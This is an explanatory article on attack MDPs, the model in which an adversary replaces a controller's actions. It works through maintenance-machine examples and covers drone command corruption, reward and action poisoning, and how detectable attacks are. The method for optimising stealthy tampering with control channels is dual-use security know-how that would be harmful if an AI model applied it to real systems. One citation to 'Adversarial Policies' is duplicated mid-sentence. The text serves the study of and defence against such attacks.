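# Attack MDPs: modelling tampering with a controller's actions as a zero-sum decision problem

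## What does it mean to tamper with a controller's actions?

An attack MDP is a mathematical model of an attacker who intercepts each action a controller chooses and can send a different one to the system being controlled. The controller can be anything that repeatedly looks at the current situation and picks an action, such as an autopilot, a heating program or a rule for reordering stock. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions in which each one affects what comes next. Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Attack MDPs belong to adversarial reinforcement learning, the branch that studies what happens when somebody interferes.

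In a drone, for instance, the control software reads the sensors at every step, estimates position and velocity, and issues four numbers: pitch for forward and backward motion, roll for sideways motion, thrust for height, and a gain that scales the overall speed. As Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) explain in *ASGARD*, these numbers sit in memory between the moment the control policy writes them and the moment the actuators read them. An attacker with a memory-corruption exploit can overwrite them in that window, for example by adding a small bias to the roll command. The sensor readings are still correct and the policy's commands still look sensible, so the attack is visible only in the drone's flight, as a slow drift off course or a crash. In their tests, a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning completed 40% of its missions when the attack corrupted one of the four commands,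 and none when it corrupted all four.

At each step, the controller chooses an intended action $a$, and the system receives an executed action $\bar a$. The path from the controller to the system is the action channel, which control engineers call the control channel. Without an attacker, the two actions are the same.

### States, actions, policies and value

An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Here, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the system moves to state $s'$ when it receives action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward received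 ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as the same reward received now.

Suppose a machine has two states, normal and degraded, and its controller has two actions, maintain and skip. Whatever the current state, maintaining makes the next state normal and skipping makes it degraded. The transitions are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
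|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Maintain | 2 | Normal |
| Normal | Skip | 3 | Degraded |
| Degraded | Maintain | 0 | Normal |
| Degraded | Skip | 1 | Degraded |

Maintenance always reduces the immediate reward by one unit, and a degraded machine yields two units less than a normal one under the same action. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sorts policies by how much information they use. A history-dependent policy may use all the states and actions so far, as in "maintain if the last two actions were both skips". A Markov policy may use only the current state and the time, as in "skip on every tenth step". A stationary policy uses only the current state. Each of these classes contains the next, since a policy need not use all the information available. A policy in any class may also be randomised,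 which means that it gives probabilities for the actions ("when normal, maintain with probability 0.7") and the action is drawn at random from them. A deterministic policy specifies a single action. Papers on attacks often write "stationary Markov policy" for a rule that uses only the current state, whether or not it is deterministic.

The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

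$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Under the policy "always maintain", a normal machine earns 2 and stays normal. Its value therefore satisfies $V(\text{normal}) = 2 + 0.9\,V(\text{normal})$, so $V(\text{normal}) = 20$. A degraded machine earns 0 and becomes normal, so $V(\text{degraded}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$.

Could another policy do better? The test is the Bellman equation, which requires that the value of each state equal the best available sum of reward now and discounted value next:

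$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In the normal state, maintaining gives $2 + 0.9 \times 20 = 20$ and skipping gives $3 + 0.9 \times 18 = 19.2$. In the degraded state, maintaining gives 18 and skipping gives $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$. Maintaining is better in both states, so by the theorem that Grand-Clément calls fundamental for MDPs, no other policy earns more from either state, even if it uses memory or randomises. A single skip gains 1 today and loses $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ through the worse state tomorrow, a net loss of 0.8. Never maintaining earns only 12 from the normal state and 10 from the degraded state.

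The test needs to cover both states. Consider a controller that maintains a normal machine but skips once the machine has degraded. Its value starting from normal is 20, the same as the best policy's, because the machine never degrades and so the controller never skips. Its value starting from degraded is 10. A designer could ordinarily ignore a flaw in a state that the system never reaches, but an attacker who can alter the controller's commands can degrade the machine by changing just one.

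### What the attacker can see and do

The threat model, which sets out what each side knows and can do, comes from *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021), where the controller is called the victim. The controller follows a fixed, stationary Markov policy, which may be randomised. The attacker sees the current state and the controller's intended action, and can replace that action. The controller does not see the executed action.

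The model specifies the order of events within a step. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step at the points where information passes between the parties. In an attack on actions alone, the controller first observes the system's state and picks an action. The attacker, who now knows both the state and the action, either replaces the action or lets it through. The system then moves according to the action it receives. The controller can't surprise the attacker by randomising, because the attacker sees the chosen action before deciding what to send.

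In the machine example, the attacker can change "maintain" to "skip". The controller then finds a degraded machine and orders maintenance again, and the attacker changes the order again. The controller's log contains only maintenance orders. An engineer who compared it with the machine's condition would immediately see that something was wrong, since maintenance never fails in this example. In a system with random transitions, the evidence is weaker and takes time to build up, and Russo and Proutiere devote much of their paper to how long detection takes. In either case, the fixed policy cannot use this evidence, because it maps the current state to an action and keeps no record of whether earlier orders had their usual effect.

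Is a fixed policy a reasonable thing to assume? *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which concerns a different attack, one mounted through an opponent in a two-player game, *Adversarial Policies* (2019)

 defends the assumption as the common case of "a pre-trained model deployed with static weights". The drone offers a more physical reason. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the policy sits in read-only memory, where the attacker cannot touch it, while the software recomputes the commands at every step and so has to keep them in writable memory. The weak point is the output, and the policy behind it stays as it was.

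The model makes more generous assumptions about the attacker, who may observe the full state and wait for the worst moment to act. It also covers simpler attacks that ignore the state, such as adding a constant bias to a roll command without knowing where the drone is. The model therefore represents the worst case for tampering with actions, but it excludes attackers who falsify sensor readings, rewrite the policy or move the system directly.

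### Attacks on a controller that is still learning

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) separates test-time attacks, which leave a trained policy unchanged, from training-time attacks, which change the policy. It studies a training-time attack on a learner that keeps a table estimating how good each action is in each state and updates it after every reward. The attacker adds a number to each reward before the learner receives it, until the table favours a policy the attacker chose. *When Can You Poison Rewards* (2026) studies the same kind of goal and measures the attacker's effort as the total size of the changes to the rewards.

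Training-time attacks can also use the action channel. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker swaps the learner's actions, and the learner receives the reward and next state that the swapped action produced. The physical act is the same as on the drone, but the attacker's goal is to make the learner adopt a target policy, and the damage can outlast the tampering. When the policy is fixed, the damage lasts only as long as the tampering and its after-effects on the system. For example, once the attacker stops tampering with the machine, one maintenance order restores it.

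Russo and Proutiere call tampering with the control channel "poisoning", even though the policy in their model has finished learning. The term can mislead because many papers use it only for corrupted training.

### Where the attack MDP comes from

Control engineers studied tampering with actions before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) considers an attacker who replaces the signal on the control channel while the controller runs any detection test it chooses. McMahan and colleagues note in their review that the first attacks in reinforcement learning mostly targeted observations and aimed to do large damage at the current time. Russo and Proutiere also started with observations. In work they circulated in 2019 and presented in 2021 as *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, they modelled falsifying observations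 as a decision process for the attacker. They released their paper on the action channel as a preprint in September 2021 and published it at the American Control Conference in 2022.

They argued that an optimal attack minimises the whole stream of rewards, whereas many earlier attacks used gradient methods that targeted only the immediate reward. The machine example shows how such a short-sighted attack can fail. Suppose that the reward depends on the action the machine receives. In either state, "maintain" earns one unit less than "skip", so an attacker who wants the lowest immediate reward would order maintenance. The controller is already ordering maintenance, so this attack does no harm. Ordering "skip" is harmful because it gives the controller an extra unit today but leaves the machine degraded tomorrow.

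Russo and Proutiere somewhat overstate this complaint. They equate attacks that use the Q-value with minimising the instantaneous reward. But the Q-value is the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of following the policy from then on, so it does count the future, though not any further tampering. In the machine example, skipping maintenance in the normal state has a Q-value of 19.2, compared with 20 for maintaining, so an attacker guided by Q-values would still find the harmful order. Such an attacker fails in systems where one altered action achieves little but a series of them achieves a lot.

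At least one attack on actions before 2021 planned more than one step ahead. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) compared a myopic attacker, who chooses each alteration as if no other will follow, with a look-ahead attacker, who spreads a budget of alterations over a window of future steps. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attacker did significantly more damage. Russo and Proutiere cite this work and class it as a gradient method with a finite horizon. Their own formulation treats the attacker's problem as an MDP with an infinite horizon, so the established theory of MDPs applies to it.

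The term "attack MDP" is slightly older than Russo and Proutiere's paper. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used "higher-level attack MDP" for reward poisoning. The state of their process includes the learner's table of estimates, because that table changes during the attack. Russo and Proutiere used the term for the process that arises when the policy is fixed and the attacker works through the action channel. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) still uses it differently, to describe an intruder's route through a computer network, with no controller's actions to replace.

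## How does the attacker's problem become an MDP?

An attacker who can replace a controller's actions makes one decision per step, and each decision affects the situations the attacker faces later. An MDP can describe this problem if a record of the attacker's current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. For this attacker, the record consists of the system's state and the action the controller has just chosen.

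### One step of the attacked system

At time $t$ the system is in state $s_t$. In symbols, the rest of the step runs as follows:

1. The controller observes $s_t$ and draws an intended action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, the probabilities its policy gives in that state.
2. The attacker observes the pair $(s_t, a_t)$ and draws an executed action $\bar a_t$ from $\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The rule $\phi$ is the attack policy. An attacker who lets the order through sends $\bar a_t = a_t$.
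3. The system receives $\bar a_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \bar a_t)$.
4. The controller observes $s_{t+1}$ and draws $a_{t+1}$, so the attacker now faces the pair $(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$.

Salehi and Pattabiraman describe a drone attack that adds a constant bias $b$ to every command. This is the deterministic attack policy $\phi(s,a) = a + b$.

Russo and Proutiere define the attack MDP as

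$$\bar M = (S \times A,\; A,\; P^{\pi},\; \bar r).$$

Its states are all pairs $(s,a)$ of a system state and an intended action. Its actions are the executed actions $\bar a$. Its transition probabilities are

$$P^{\pi}(s', a' \mid s, a, \bar a) = \pi(a' \mid s')\, P(s' \mid s, \bar a).$$

The attacker chooses the reward $\bar r(s,a,\bar a)$, which in the zero-sum case is minus the controller's reward. The attacker also has a discount factor, which may differ from the controller's.

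A controller runs the machine from the maintenance example and orders maintenance with probability 0.9 in either state. If the machine is normal, the controller orders maintenance and the attacker sends "skip" instead, the machine degrades with probability 1. The controller then draws its next order, so the attacker's next pair is (degraded, maintain) with probability $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ and (degraded, skip) with probability 0.1.

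The attacker does not choose its first pair either. If the system starts in $s_0$, the first pair is $(s_0, a)$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s_0)$. The value of an attack from $s_0$ is therefore the average of the attacker's values for the pairs $(s_0, a)$, weighted by these probabilities.

### Why the pairs have the Markov property

Russo and Proutiere state that the attacker faces an MDP without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Let $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \bar a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$ be everything the attacker has seen when it makes its decision at time $t$. The chain rule of probability splits the chance of the next pair into two factors:

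$$\Pr(s', a' \mid h_t, \bar a_t) = \Pr(s' \mid h_t, \bar a_t)\;\Pr(a' \mid h_t, \bar a_t, s').$$

The original system is an MDP, so its next state depends only on its current state and the action it receives. The factor for $s'$ is therefore $P(s' \mid s_t, \bar a_t)$. The controller's next action depends only on the new state, so the factor for $a'$ is $\pi(a' \mid s')$. Their product is the transition formula above. It contains nothing from before time $t$ and is the same at every $t$, so the transition law is Markov and stationary. The probabilities sum to one because $\pi(a' \mid s')$ sums to one over $a'$ for each $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s_t, \bar a_t)$ sums to one over $s'$.

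The derivation holds however the attacker picks $\bar a_t$. Even if the attacker uses the whole past to choose it, the next pair depends only on the current pair and $\bar a_t$.

All the assumptions about the controller enter through the factor $\pi(a' \mid s')$. If the policy were not stationary, this factor would change over time. For example, if the machine's controller performed maintenance only on even-numbered steps, the attacker's state would have to include whether the step is odd or even.

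If the policy were not Markov, the factor could depend on earlier events. A designer can easily miss such a dependence, as the drone example shows. The drone's policy computes commands from the current state and a goal. An attacker who knows only position and velocity cannot work out the probabilities of the next command, so the MDP's state has to include the goal.

The Markov assumption is slightly stronger than the proof needs. A controller that alternates between maintaining and skipping remembers its last order, so its policy has the form $\pi(a' \mid s', a)$. The pair already contains the last intended action $a$, so the pairs still form an MDP. If the controller's choice depends on its last two orders, the pairs no longer form an MDP. McMahan and colleagues fix this by adding the controller's memory to the attacker's state. The enlarged MDP grows polynomially with the size of the controller's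 policy, written as a table from histories to action probabilities, but that table can be huge. The machine and its controller can produce four combinations of state and order at each step, so a memory of ten steps has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible contents.

The controller's policy $\pi$ also has to be fixed. If the controller learned from its results, $\pi$ would change during the attack, so the attacker's state would have to include what the controller had learned. If the controller could choose a new policy in response to the attacker's, the attacker would no longer have a single law $P^{\pi}$ to plan against, and the problem would be a game between the two.

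*Adversarial Policies* uses the same reduction for an attacker who plays against the victim in a two-player game. Once the victim's policy is fixed, its choices become part of the environment's randomness, and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. This attacker sees the state but not the victim's move when it picks its own, so its MDP keeps the original states, and the transition probabilities average over the victim's possible moves.

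### The machine as an attack MDP

If the machine's controller always maintains, the attacker only ever meets two pairs. Each executed action then leads to one certain result.

| Current pair | Executed action | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (Normal, maintain) | Maintain | (Normal, maintain) |
| (Normal, maintain) | Skip | (Degraded, maintain) |
| (Degraded, maintain) | Maintain | (Normal, maintain) |
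| (Degraded, maintain) | Skip | (Degraded, maintain) |

An attacker who knows the machine's condition already knows what the controller will order, so the intended action adds no information here. The same is true for any deterministic policy. In that case, Russo and Proutiere drop the intended action from the equations they use to compute an attack, and McMahan and colleagues shrink the attacker's state set to $S$.

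A controller that maintains with probability 0.9 and skips otherwise can produce all four pairs.

| Current pair | Executed action | Next pair, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| (Normal, maintain) | Maintain | (Normal, maintain) 0.9; (Normal, skip) 0.1 |
| (Normal, maintain) | Skip | (Degraded, maintain) 0.9; (Degraded, skip) 0.1 |
| (Normal, skip) | Maintain | (Normal, maintain) 0.9; (Normal, skip) 0.1 |
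| (Normal, skip) | Skip | (Degraded, maintain) 0.9; (Degraded, skip) 0.1 |
| (Degraded, maintain) | Maintain | (Normal, maintain) 0.9; (Normal, skip) 0.1 |
| (Degraded, maintain) | Skip | (Degraded, maintain) 0.9; (Degraded, skip) 0.1 |
| (Degraded, skip) | Maintain | (Normal, maintain) 0.9; (Normal, skip) 0.1 |
| (Degraded, skip) | Skip | (Degraded, maintain) 0.9; (Degraded, skip) 0.1 |

The intended action $a$ does not appear on the right-hand side of the transition formula, so once the attacker has chosen what to send, $a$ has no effect on the probabilities of the next pair. The state includes $a$ because the attacker's reward may depend on it and because it may restrict what the attacker can send.

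### Limits on what the attacker can send

Suppose an attacker can delete a maintenance order but cannot forge one. It can send either action when the controller orders maintenance, but only "skip" when the controller orders a skip. This removes the two of the table's eight rows in which the attacker changes "skip" to "maintain". The attacker's state cannot be only "normal", because whether it can send "maintain" also depends on what the controller has just ordered.

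A per-step limit of this kind is a set $\bar A(s,a) \subseteq A$ of the executed actions the attacker can choose from in state $(s,a)$. An MDP may offer different actions in different states, so the limit fits into the attack MDP without changing the transition formula. An attack policy respects the limit if it gives probability zero to every action outside $\bar A(s,a)$.

Russo and Proutiere build the set from a distance $d$ between actions and a maximum size $\varepsilon$:

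$$\bar A_a(\varepsilon; d) = \{\bar a \in A : d(\bar a, a) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

In one example, a warehouse has room for 35 items, and its controller decides each day how many to order. The distance between the controller's order and the attacker's altered order is the difference in quantity. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the attacker can change an order for 10 items to anything from 7 to 13. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it can't change any order.

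In this definition, the limit depends only on the intended action, but McMahan and colleagues let it depend on the state as well. They test their attacks on a controller that has to cross a grid, and assume that guards watch most of the cells. The attacker can send any move in an unguarded cell but only the intended action in a guarded one, where the set of allowed actions is therefore $\{a\}$. Both kinds of limit apply to each step separately. With a cap on the total number of changed actions, the attacker would also need to know how many changes it had already made.

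Without a per-step limit, an attacker whose reward is minus the controller's can ignore the intended action $a$ when it decides what to send. It has the same options for every $a$, and each option has the same effect on the next state. The intended action may still affect the reward at the current step, but that part of the reward is already fixed when the attacker acts. If there is a penalty for each altered order, the attacker does have to consider the intended action, because it should leave a skip alone and consider replacing only maintenance orders.

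Even with a limit, the system state alone would be enough, without the pair, if the attacker chose a complete plan before the controller moved, naming a replacement for every possible order. But with $n$ available actions there are up to $n^n$ such plans, which is 4 for the machine and 10 billion for a system with ten actions. With pairs, a ten-action system needs at most 100 combinations of intended and executed action for each system state.

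Some attackers have to act before they can see an order. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider one who feeds false data to the machine learning models inside a system such as a self-driving car. In each state the attacker picks a target action $a^\dagger$ and succeeds in causing it with a known probability $\alpha$, which can depend on the state and the target. If the attempt fails, the car acts as it would have done anyway. In the notation used here, the transition law is

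$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, a^\dagger) = \alpha\, P(s' \mid s, a^\dagger) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The attacker's state is only $s$, because the controller's action is still uncertain when the attacker decides.

In the machine example, an attacker who sees the controller's order before acting can do the same damage with fewer attempts. Suppose the attacker wants a skip, each attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha = 0.5$, and the controller orders maintenance with probability 0.9. An attacker who acts before the order makes an attempt in every step and gets a degraded machine with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. An attacker on the action channel makes an attempt only when it sees a maintenance order, which happens in 90% of steps, and gets a degraded machine with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$. Making fewer attempts is an advantage if they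 use up resources or might give the attacker away.

### The combined policy and the altered system

When an attack policy $\phi$ acts on a controller's policy $\pi$, the system receives actions with the probabilities

$$(\phi \circ \pi)(\bar a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \phi(\bar a \mid s, a).$$

Russo and Proutiere call $\phi \circ \pi$ the overall policy of the system. Suppose the attacker deletes half of all maintenance orders at random and doesn't change skips. Under the controller that orders maintenance with probability 0.9, the machine receives maintenance with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. To someone who sees only the machine's condition and the actions it receives, this looks the same as an ordinary controller that maintains 45% of the time.

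In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) draw the same distinction for a much wider range of causes, including a human supervisor who overrides dangerous actions and a robot with damaged actuators. They call the agent's own rule the virtual policy and the rule that the executed actions follow the empirical policy. In their model, the probabilities of the executed actions can depend on the whole virtual policy. For instance, a supervisor might inspect the inner workings of a neural network before letting it act. The attacker in an attack MDP responds only to the state and the one action the controller drew. If the policy is fixed and there is no per-step limit, this narrower access does not restrict the possible empirical policies, because the attacker can ignore the intended action and draw its own with any probabilities.

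The controller, which cannot see the executed actions, has a different view of the same attack. From its side, the system seems to follow the transition law

$$P^{\phi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\bar a} \phi(\bar a \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, \bar a),$$

which averages the true transition probabilities over the attacker's possible replacements. When the attacker deletes half of the maintenance orders, the controller finds that maintenance fails half the time.

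An attack can therefore be described as a new policy acting on the true system, or as the old policy acting on an altered system. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for the next system state:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P^{\phi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\bar a} (\phi \circ \pi)(\bar a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, \bar a).$$

This follows from substituting the two definitions and exchanging the order of the sums. In the example, the probability of a normal machine is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.45$ on the left side and $0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0 = 0.45$ on the right.

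The combined policy omits some information that the altered transition law retains. A second attacker could ignore the controller's orders and maintain the machine with probability 0.45. The combined policy and the probability of every sequence of machine states would be the same as before. So would the controller's expected reward, whether the reward depends on the intended or the executed action. But the controller's log would differ. After a skip, the machine is always degraded under the first attack but normal 45% of the time under the second, which should be impossible.

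The harm to the controller thus depends on $\phi \circ \pi$, while the evidence it has of an attack depends on $P^{\phi}$. Russo and Proutiere measure how detectable an attack is by comparing $P^{\phi}$ with $P$. The controller's action probabilities cancel at each step of this comparison, because the controller responds to a given state in the same way whether or not it is under attack.

### What the attacker needs to know

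An attacker can plan an attack in advance only if they can write out the attack MDP. Otherwise, they may still learn how to attack by trial and error.

| Part of the problem | To plan | To learn |
|---|---|---|
| System dynamics, $P$ | Know the transition probabilities | Observe the state at each step |
| Controller's policy, $\pi$ | Know the action probabilities | Observe each intended action |
| Controller's reward, $r$ | Know the reward function | Observe or compute each reward |
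| Per-step limit | Know which actions it can send | Know which actions it can send |

Russo and Proutiere call an attacker white-box if it knows $P$ and $\pi$, and black-box if it has to learn. They assume the attacker knows the reward function. An attacker with its own goal, such as pushing a drone off course, can compute its reward from what it sees and does not need the controller's reward.

Knowing the system is not enough to plan an attack if the controller's policy is secret. In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker may know the rules of the game perfectly and still face unknown dynamics, because the victim's choices are part of them. The exception is an attacker with no per-step limit whose reward depends only on the states and the executed actions. It can choose every action the system executes, so it does not need to know what the controller would have done. Choi and colleagues point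 out that an attacker with full control over the system's actions only has to find the shortest path to the state it wants.

Their own attacker is weaker and has to know more. It knows the car's whole state machine and its own chance of success for each target action, and it has an estimate of how the car behaves when left alone. Knowing only the current state's weak points would not be enough. In their example, the attacker wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane, and can push it towards either decelerating or parking. The better choice depends on how easily the attacker could fool the models the car will use in those later states, even if it does not use them while keeping its lane.

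A learning attacker does not need these probabilities. At each step it records the current pair, the action it sent, its reward and the next pair, which are the data a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs. McMahan and colleagues note that an attacker with a finished policy can forget each step's details as soon as the next step begins. While learning, however, the attacker has to store its estimates, and a simple table has one entry for each combination of $s$, $a$ and $\bar a$. For a system with 100 states and 10 actions, the table needs up to 10,000 entries, ten times as many as for the original control problem.

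The attacker also needs opportunities to practise, because it has to tamper with a running system many times before it knows what works, and each attempt may expose it. For tasks that end and restart, McMahan and colleagues treat every run as an attack on a new victim with the same policy. A fleet of drones running identical software would fit. So would a simulator or a stolen copy of the controller, where the attacker could practise unseen.

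## In what sense is the problem zero-sum?

The attacker's reward in an attack MDP is usually the controller's reward with the sign reversed, which Russo and Proutiere describe as the classical zero-sum formulation. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' payoffs add up to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. The attack MDP meets this condition at each step, but it does so over the whole problem only if both sides weigh future rewards in the same way. Even then, the controller is an unusual player because it never makes a choice.

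### Why the discount factors have to match

Let $r_t$ be the controller's reward at step $t$. The attacker earns $-r_t$ and discounts it by its own factor $\bar\gamma$. Averaged over the controller's first order, the attacker's value and the controller's value from the same starting state then add up to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma^t - \bar\gamma^t)\, r_t\right].$$

If $\bar\gamma = \gamma$, every term is zero, and the attacker's value is the negative of the controller's under every attack. If the discount factors differ, the sum depends on the attack, and the two sides can have a common interest.

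Suppose the machine's controller never orders maintenance and the reward depends on the action the machine receives. The controller's discount factor is 0.9, so its value from the normal state is 12. The attacker's discount factor is only 0.4. If the attacker does nothing, the machine earns 3 and then 1 at every later step, which the attacker values at $-(3 + 0.4 \times 1/0.6) = -3.67$. If it changes every order to "maintain", the machine earns 2 at every step, and the attacker's value rises to $-2/0.6 = -3.33$. The controller's value also rises, from 12 to 20, so both sides are better off, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

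A skip raises the current reward by 1 and lowers the value of the next state by 2. An attacker with discount factor $\bar\gamma$ therefore wants skips only if $2\bar\gamma > 1$, that is, $\bar\gamma > 0.5$. In their warehouse tests, Russo and Proutiere set both discount factors to 0.95.

McMahan and colleagues have to adjust the attacker's discount factor to match the controller's. Each step in their model has four sub-steps, and the attacker earns its reward only at the last one. They give the attacker the discount factor $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that four sub-steps discount a reward as much as one full step does. For the machine, this is about 0.974. If the count of sub-steps starts at zero, the first reward arrives three sub-steps late, so every attack's total is multiplied by $\gamma^{3/4}$ and the best attack stays the same.

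### Reward for the intended or the executed action

Even with equal discount factors, "minus the controller's reward" can mean two things when the intended and executed actions differ. Russo and Proutiere compute the reward from the intended action, so the attacker earns $-r(s,a)$. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) computes it from the executed action, so the attacker earns $-r(s,\bar a)$. That paper studies robots whose commands an adversary sometimes overrides or perturbs. McMahan and colleagues also use the executed action. In their model, the system generates a reward for the altered action and passes that reward to the controller.

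Suppose that the machine's controller always orders maintenance, the attacker always substitutes "skip", and both sides discount by 0.9.

| Situation | Controller's value from normal | Controller's value from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20 | 18 |
| Always "skip", intended-action reward | 2 | 0 |
| Always "skip", executed-action reward | 12 | 10 |

With intended-action reward, the first maintenance order on a normal machine earns 2. The machine then degrades and every later order earns 0, so the total is 2. With executed-action reward, the first skip earns 3 and each later skip earns 1, so the total is $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$. The physical events are the same in both cases. The values differ by 10 because the intended-action convention subtracts one unit at every step for maintenance that nobody carried out, which totals $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ after discounting.

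The right convention depends on where the reward comes from. If the plant pays an outside contractor for each maintenance order, whether or not the work takes place, it loses that money when the attacker deletes the order, so the intended action gives the correct value. If the plant uses its own staff and spare parts, it saves them when the work does not happen, so the executed action gives the correct value.

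In the warehouse that Russo and Proutiere use as a test case, the purchase cost also depends on whether it is calculated from the intended or the executed action. Ordering costs 3 units per order plus 2 per item. If the controller orders ten items and the attacker cuts the order to seven, the cost is 23 units by the intended action and 17 by the executed one. The higher figure is correct if the warehouse pays in advance and never asks for a refund, and the lower one is correct if it pays on delivery.

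The intended-action convention can also leave out the harm altogether. In the grid that McMahan and colleagues use, the controller loses 20 units whenever it enters a lava cell, and an attacker can force it into one by changing its moves. If the reward depended on the intended move, the controller would lose nothing, because it never ordered a move into lava. The penalty is for where the controller ends up, so the reward here should depend on the executed move.

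Russo and Proutiere defend their choice as a classical assumption in control theory, where engineers compute the reward from measurements of the state. This argument is strongest when the reward depends only on the state, because the two conventions then agree. This is true of their second test case, a linear system, where they measure harm by how far the attacker drives the state from zero. The argument is weaker when the action has its own costs, as in the warehouse.

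The choice also affects what the controller could learn from its rewards. The controller knows the state and its own order, so a reward based on the intended action gives it no new information. Russo and Proutiere point out that this makes an attack harder to detect. A reward based on the executed action can reveal the attack at once if the controller sees it. For example, a controller that orders maintenance on a normal machine expects 2 units, so if it receives 3, somebody has changed the order. In an appendix, Russo and Proutiere extend their measure of detectability to this case by adding a term that compares the rewards with and without the attack. They have to assume that rewards are partly random, because an attack that changes a deterministic reward is too easy to detect. A reward can also depend on the executed action without the controller seeing it, as when the cost of wear appears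 only in the annual accounts. The attack then does the same harm as it would with a visible reward, but the controller has no extra evidence of it.

The conventions are easy to mix up because each paper contains a passage that contradicts the rest of it. In a paragraph on the limitations of their work, Russo and Proutiere state that the reward depends on the altered action. This is almost certainly a slip, because in their main text the reward depends on the original action, and their proof of the bound on the harm treats the immediate reward as something the attacker can't change. McMahan and colleagues make the reverse slip in a formula for the attacker's best reply, where they compute the attacker's immediate reward from the intended action, although their definitions use the executed one. The difference matters on the last step of a finite run, when there are no later rewards to consider.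 Under the formula as printed, an attacker of the machine would be indifferent between the two actions. If the reward depends on the executed action, the attacker should send "maintain", which gives the controller one unit less reward.

### When the controller's policy and orders stop mattering

Suppose the reward depends on the executed action and the attacker has no per-step limit. The Bellman equation for the attack MDP is then

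$$\bar V(s,a) = \max_{\bar a}\Big[-r(s,\bar a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar V(s',a')\Big].$$

The intended action $a$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker's value is the same for every $a$. Call it $W(s)$. The inner sum is then an average of the single number $W(s')$, with weights that add up to one, so it equals $W(s')$ and the controller's policy disappears:

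$$W(s) = \max_{\bar a}\Big[-r(s,\bar a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\, W(s')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the original MDP with the sign of the reward reversed. The attacker looks for the worst possible way to run the system, regardless of the controller's policy. McMahan and colleagues reach the same equations for deterministic policies, because the controller's policy does not appear in the transitions or rewards of their simplified attack MDP for action attacks. The derivation above also covers randomised policies.

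The policy keeps some influence if the attacker has only partial control. In one of the models that Tessler and colleagues study, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The expected reward for the step is

$$(1-\alpha)\, r(s,a) + \alpha\, r(s,\bar a),$$

and the transition probabilities mix in the same way. For a controller that always maintains, with an adversary that always wants a skip, the machine's value from the normal state is $20 - 8\alpha$. A controller that never maintains earns 12 for any $\alpha$. The advantage of the better policy is therefore $8(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting that Tessler and colleagues chose for their main tests of this model, it is still 7.2. At $\alpha = 1$ it is zero.

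With intended-action reward and no per-step limit, the attacker faces a different equation:

$$\bar V(s,a) = -r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\bar a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\, W(s'), \qquad W(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, \bar V(s,a).$$

The immediate reward is outside the maximum, so the best $\bar a$ again depends on $s$ alone. The policy still matters because $W$ depends on how much reward the controller receives in each state. The attacker drives the system towards the states where this particular controller receives the least reward.

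The machine has four deterministic, stationary controllers. The best attack on each of them is to send "skip" at every step, under either convention. Their values from the normal state are:

| Controller | No attack | Attacked, intended-action reward | Attacked, executed-action reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always maintains | 20 | 2 | 12 |
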